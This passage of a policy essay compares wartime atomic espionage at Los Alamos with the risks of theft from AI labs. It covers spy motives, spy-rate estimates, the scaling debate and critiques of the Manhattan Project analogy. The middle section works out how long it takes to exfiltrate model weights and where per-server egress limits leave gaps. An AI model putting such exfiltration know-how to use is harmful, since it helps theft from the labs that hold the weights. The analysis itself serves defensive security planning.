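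The Army had far more power over its staff than an employer has. About 1,600 enlisted men worked for the laboratory at Los Alamos, according to the Manhattan District's internal history, and they could not resign before the Army discharged them after the war. The Army could also transfer a suspect, as it transferred Clarence Hiskey to the Arctic. An AI lab can dismiss a suspect, who may then join a competitor. The punishments differ too. The government executed the Rosenbergs, while Linwei Ding received just under a year in prison for stealing Google's secrets. But the Army's power to assign people also let spies in. It sent David Greenglass, Oscar Seborer and George Koval to the project because it needed their skills, whereas an AI lab chooses everyone it hires.

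Isolation slowed spying at Los Alamos but did not prevent it. During the war, staff could not receive visitors, and their families could not live within 40 miles unless they lived on the site. Ruth Greenglass rented an apartment in Albuquerque, outside that limit. Today, an AI lab employee in San Francisco can meet anyone after work or send an encrypted message from home. Few AI labs could isolate their staff as Los Alamos did. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead.

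An AI lab has far fewer people to check than the Army had. Wellerstein found that the Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak, so few of them at Los Alamos that they barely show on a graph. Most of the rest built or ran plants and could not have described the bomb. A much larger share of a lab's staff knows something a rival would want. By one measure cited in AI Frontiers, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, which gives the Chinese government more researchers whose relatives it could threaten. But foreign birth was a poor guide to who spied at Los Alamos, where three of the four known spies were born in New York.

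### Why people would spy now

In the 1940s, Communism had followers among educated people in many countries, and some of them were willing to risk prison or death to help the Soviet Union. No government that wants AI secrets today inspires that kind of devotion abroad. China would have to rely more on money, pressure on families, and the patriotism of its own citizens.

Those motives can be strong, and they often mix. Fuchs began to spy out of conviction but later took money from the KGB. He told his courier that he accepted it to prove his loyalty, because he had heard that the KGB used payments to bind its agents. Relatives also helped Fuchs, Greenglass and Seborer. Fuchs's sister, for example, helped him make contact with his courier.

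Theodore Hall spied partly because he did not want other countries to be able to blackmail the Soviet Union with the bomb, a motive that could exist without Communism. A researcher who feared that one company or government would control the most powerful AI might leak secrets about it for a similar reason, without admiring the country that benefited. Others believe on principle that software should be open, and might publish a method instead of selling it. That would help every rival at once, and investigators would have no meeting with a foreign agent to observe.

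Nobody can measure whether these motives together are as strong as the appeal of Communism was in 1944. Labs can reasonably expect fewer volunteers like Fuchs and Hall, and more people who spy for pay or under threat. A lab's counterintelligence staff would have a better chance of noticing these recruits, because a foreign service has to approach them first.

### How quickly a model could leave

Stealing the bomb's design required someone with access to the project, but a hacker abroad could steal an AI model without meeting an employee. If a model has N weights of b bytes each and the thief can send r bits a second, copying it takes 8Nb ÷ r seconds, because a byte is eight bits.

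A model with one trillion weights at one byte each is a one-terabyte file. For comparison, Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project over several years, or 30 megabytes of text at 3,000 characters a page.

| Speed of the connection | One terabyte of weights | Text of 10,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | A quarter of a second |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 24 seconds |

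A thief could take the whole model overnight on the faster connection, before anyone looked at the logs. The slower one would give the lab more than a week to notice, which is why RAND suggested limiting outgoing data.

A lab cannot simply cut its connections, because it has to send answers to customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sends out a billion answers a day, each 2,000 bytes long. That is two terabytes a day, so a thief could hide a one-terabyte model in half a day's traffic. But if 1,000 separate groups of machines each hold a copy of the model and share the work equally, each group normally sends out only two gigabytes a day. At that rate, a full copy would take 500 days to leave any one group. The lab could therefore set a strict limit on how much data each group sends out, with some room for busy hours, and customers would not notice.

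Such a limit has gaps. A thief could compress the weights to half a byte each, which would halve the transfer time and make the model only somewhat worse. An insider could copy the file to a pocket-sized terabyte drive and walk out. Algorithmic secrets would still get out, because a connection that takes nine days to send the weights could send the text of everything the atomic spies supplied in less than half a minute.

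At Los Alamos, the fence alarm went off in strong winds, and the laboratory stopped using it after January 1945. A lab today can record every file an employee opens and require two people to approve a risky action. Anne Neuberger, a former National Security Agency official, told AI Frontiers that the agency adopted this two-person rule for sensitive data after Edward Snowden's leaks. Such controls make it harder to copy model weights unnoticed, but they cannot record what an employee remembers and tells people outside the lab.

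Investigators may also be less likely to get another Venona, since anyone can now download an app with strong encryption.

### The spy rate at Los Alamos, applied to a lab

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) names four people who spied there during the war. The laboratory had 3,000 staff at its wartime peak, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, so about one in 750 was a known spy. This ratio is only a rough guide.

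A hypothetical lab with 3,000 employees and the same rate of one spy per 750 people would have four spies on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 1/750)^3,000, or about 98 percent. Other ways of counting give very different answers.

| Spies counted | Divided by | Expected spies in a lab of 3,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at Los Alamos | 3,000 laboratory staff | 4 | 98% |
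| 4 at Los Alamos | 6,000 residents of the town | 2 | 86% |
| 2 at Los Alamos, the number publicly known before 1995 | 3,000 laboratory staff | 2 | 86% |
| About 10 across the project | 485,000 people hired during the war | 0.06 | 6% |

The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* gives the town's population as 6,000, but that includes children and others who did not work in the laboratory. The peak staff of 3,000 is a better denominator for the laboratory's spy rate, though still imperfect, because the four spies did not all arrive at once and, as Wellerstein points out, far more people work for an organization over its lifetime than on its busiest day. Counting everyone who ever worked in the laboratory would lower the rate, but by less than at the plants, where workers left much more often.

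The number of spies is just as uncertain. According to Klehr and Haynes, the public knew of only Fuchs and Greenglass until 1995, so the same calculation would once have counted two spies instead of four. Others may still be unidentified. Chance also matters a great deal with so few cases, and Los Alamos might easily have had two spies or eight with the same underlying risk.

Even a perfect count would describe one group of people at a time when many physicists had Communist friends and the Soviet Union was an American ally. There is no reason to expect the same rate among AI researchers in 2026, which could be lower because fewer people share a rival's ideology, or higher because a lab's checks are weaker. The result is therefore an illustration, not an estimate, but it does show that a very low rate is enough to make a spy likely in a large organization. To bring the chance down to 10 percent,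 the lab of 3,000 would need fewer than about one spy in every 28,000 people it hired, and no known vetting system can guarantee that.

### Ideas, scale and skill

The implosion concept was valuable to the Soviet Union partly because a spy could describe it in a few pages. Whether AI labs hold secrets of that kind depends on how AI progress happens, which researchers have debated for years.

According to the scaling hypothesis, current methods are enough to produce AI that transforms the economy, provided that companies build large enough models and train them with enough computing power. If that is true, a rival gains relatively little by stealing ideas, because it needs chips, electricity and money instead. If progress depends on a few short insights that only the leading lab has, one good spy could erase most of that lab's lead. In a middle case, the general approach is public but making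 it work takes a great deal of engineering. The writer Gwern Branwen, who defends the scaling hypothesis, warns never to underestimate "the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes." Spies could supply that too, as Russell McNutt did with plans for the Oak Ridge plant, but they would have to pass on more material than a few short insights.

Short ideas are more valuable to a rival that cannot buy enough chips. General Groves tried to slow the Soviet Union by cornering the world's uranium, but the stolen plutonium design helped the Soviets make better use of the ore they had. A stolen training method that needs less computing power could weaken American chip controls in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner guessed in 2024 that those controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, and that stolen methods could be as useful as a cluster of chips ten times larger. If these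 rough figures are anywhere near right, stealing methods could more than cancel the effect of the controls.

If the scaling hypothesis is right, a model's weights are more valuable to steal, because they contain the result of all the computing power the lab paid for. The Manhattan Project had no equivalent, since a country that obtained the complete bomb design still had to produce the plutonium. Stolen weights are a finished product, and the thief needs only enough chips to run them.

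Spies have always had trouble passing on tacit knowledge. An experienced researcher can often tell which of ten ideas is worth a month's work without being able to explain why. A foreign service could bring the spy home instead, as the Soviet Union did with Koval and Seborer, but neither man seems to have helped the Soviet bomb program much afterward.

AI may have changed espionage most by making researchers' skill easier to steal. AI systems now do much of the research at leading labs, and some of the skill that only people used to have is in the models' weights. A thief who stole such a model would get a capable research assistant that could write code, run experiments and work out why something had failed. Soviet scientists could not get this kind of help from Fuchs's papers. The labs' AI agents also leave written records of what they tried and how it turned out, so a spy may now be able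 to copy knowledge that a human team might never have written down.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner described an extreme case in which China steals a model that can do AI research by itself and uses the copy to speed up its own work, eliminating the American lead. China would need enough chips to run many copies and train new models, and it has fewer than the United States. The stolen model would also have to be much better at research than the ones China could already download or build, as an unreleased model might be.

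Faster research also makes each month of lead worth more. Stolen weights may go out of date sooner, but a rival that closes the gap by three months gains more progress than it would have a few years ago.

Espionage could do some damage even if it saved the thief little time. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of a race to develop AI, in which competitors can move faster by neglecting safety. The danger is greatest when the competitors are hostile to each other and, if they can see each other's progress, when the leader is only slightly ahead. Spying tends to increase hostility and shrink the lead. In a later, more complex model, a close race can sometimes be safer, because a rival that is far behind may feel it has to take extreme risks. Hostility increases the danger in both models. In a historical parallel, the exposure of Alan Nunn May in 1946 may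 have reduced the chances of putting atomic weapons under international control.

### Objections to the analogy itself

Some historians and policy writers think the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to AI altogether. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, noted that someone called for a new one almost every week, for causes from cancer to solar power. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, answered such calls for AI before ChatGPT existed and conceded only one similarity.

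In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and the following year the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) considers this framing one of several ways nuclear analogies mislead AI policy. She cites two experts who point out that releasing a powerful, general-purpose technology to the public has no nuclear parallel. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an AI Frontiers article, also argues that AI is too general a technology for policy based on the nuclear analogy.

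Other critics focus on who is in charge. CAFE, a legal commentary site, points out that the Manhattan Project built a government-owned weapon during a war that Congress had declared. It contrasts this with the Genesis Mission, a federal AI-for-science program announced in 2025 that relies on private partners. Zhang, in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, describes Washington as a customer waiting in line for services it neither controls nor fully understands.

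Most of these writers object to a crash program or a nuclear-style treaty, not to comparisons of how spies operate. Someone who volunteers to spy is hard to detect whether the secret is a bomb or a training method. But two of their points also matter for espionage. Public release gives a rival a legal way to learn from a lab's models, and the bomb offered no equivalent. And because the secrets belong to companies, the government cannot simply order the security measures that Groves ordered.

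One can also favor stricter security without wanting a new Manhattan Project. Arnold compares the labs to private nuclear facilities and thinks staff working on the highest-risk models should have federal clearances, but he says a full Manhattan Project-style program may not be necessary. He would leave low-risk models unregulated.

A theft from a European company in the 1970s may be a closer precedent for AI labs than Los Alamos. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a consortium that enriched uranium for civilian power stations. Security was fairly loose because the Dutch were not building a weapon. Khan had legitimate access to centrifuge designs and seems to have taken them mainly out of patriotism. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, and the designs became the basis of the country's enrichment program. A Dutch court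 convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

Khan's employer, like an AI lab, was a commercial firm with an international staff and a technology with both civilian and military uses. Pakistan also had to find the engineers, money and equipment to use what he brought, and it did not test a bomb until 1998.
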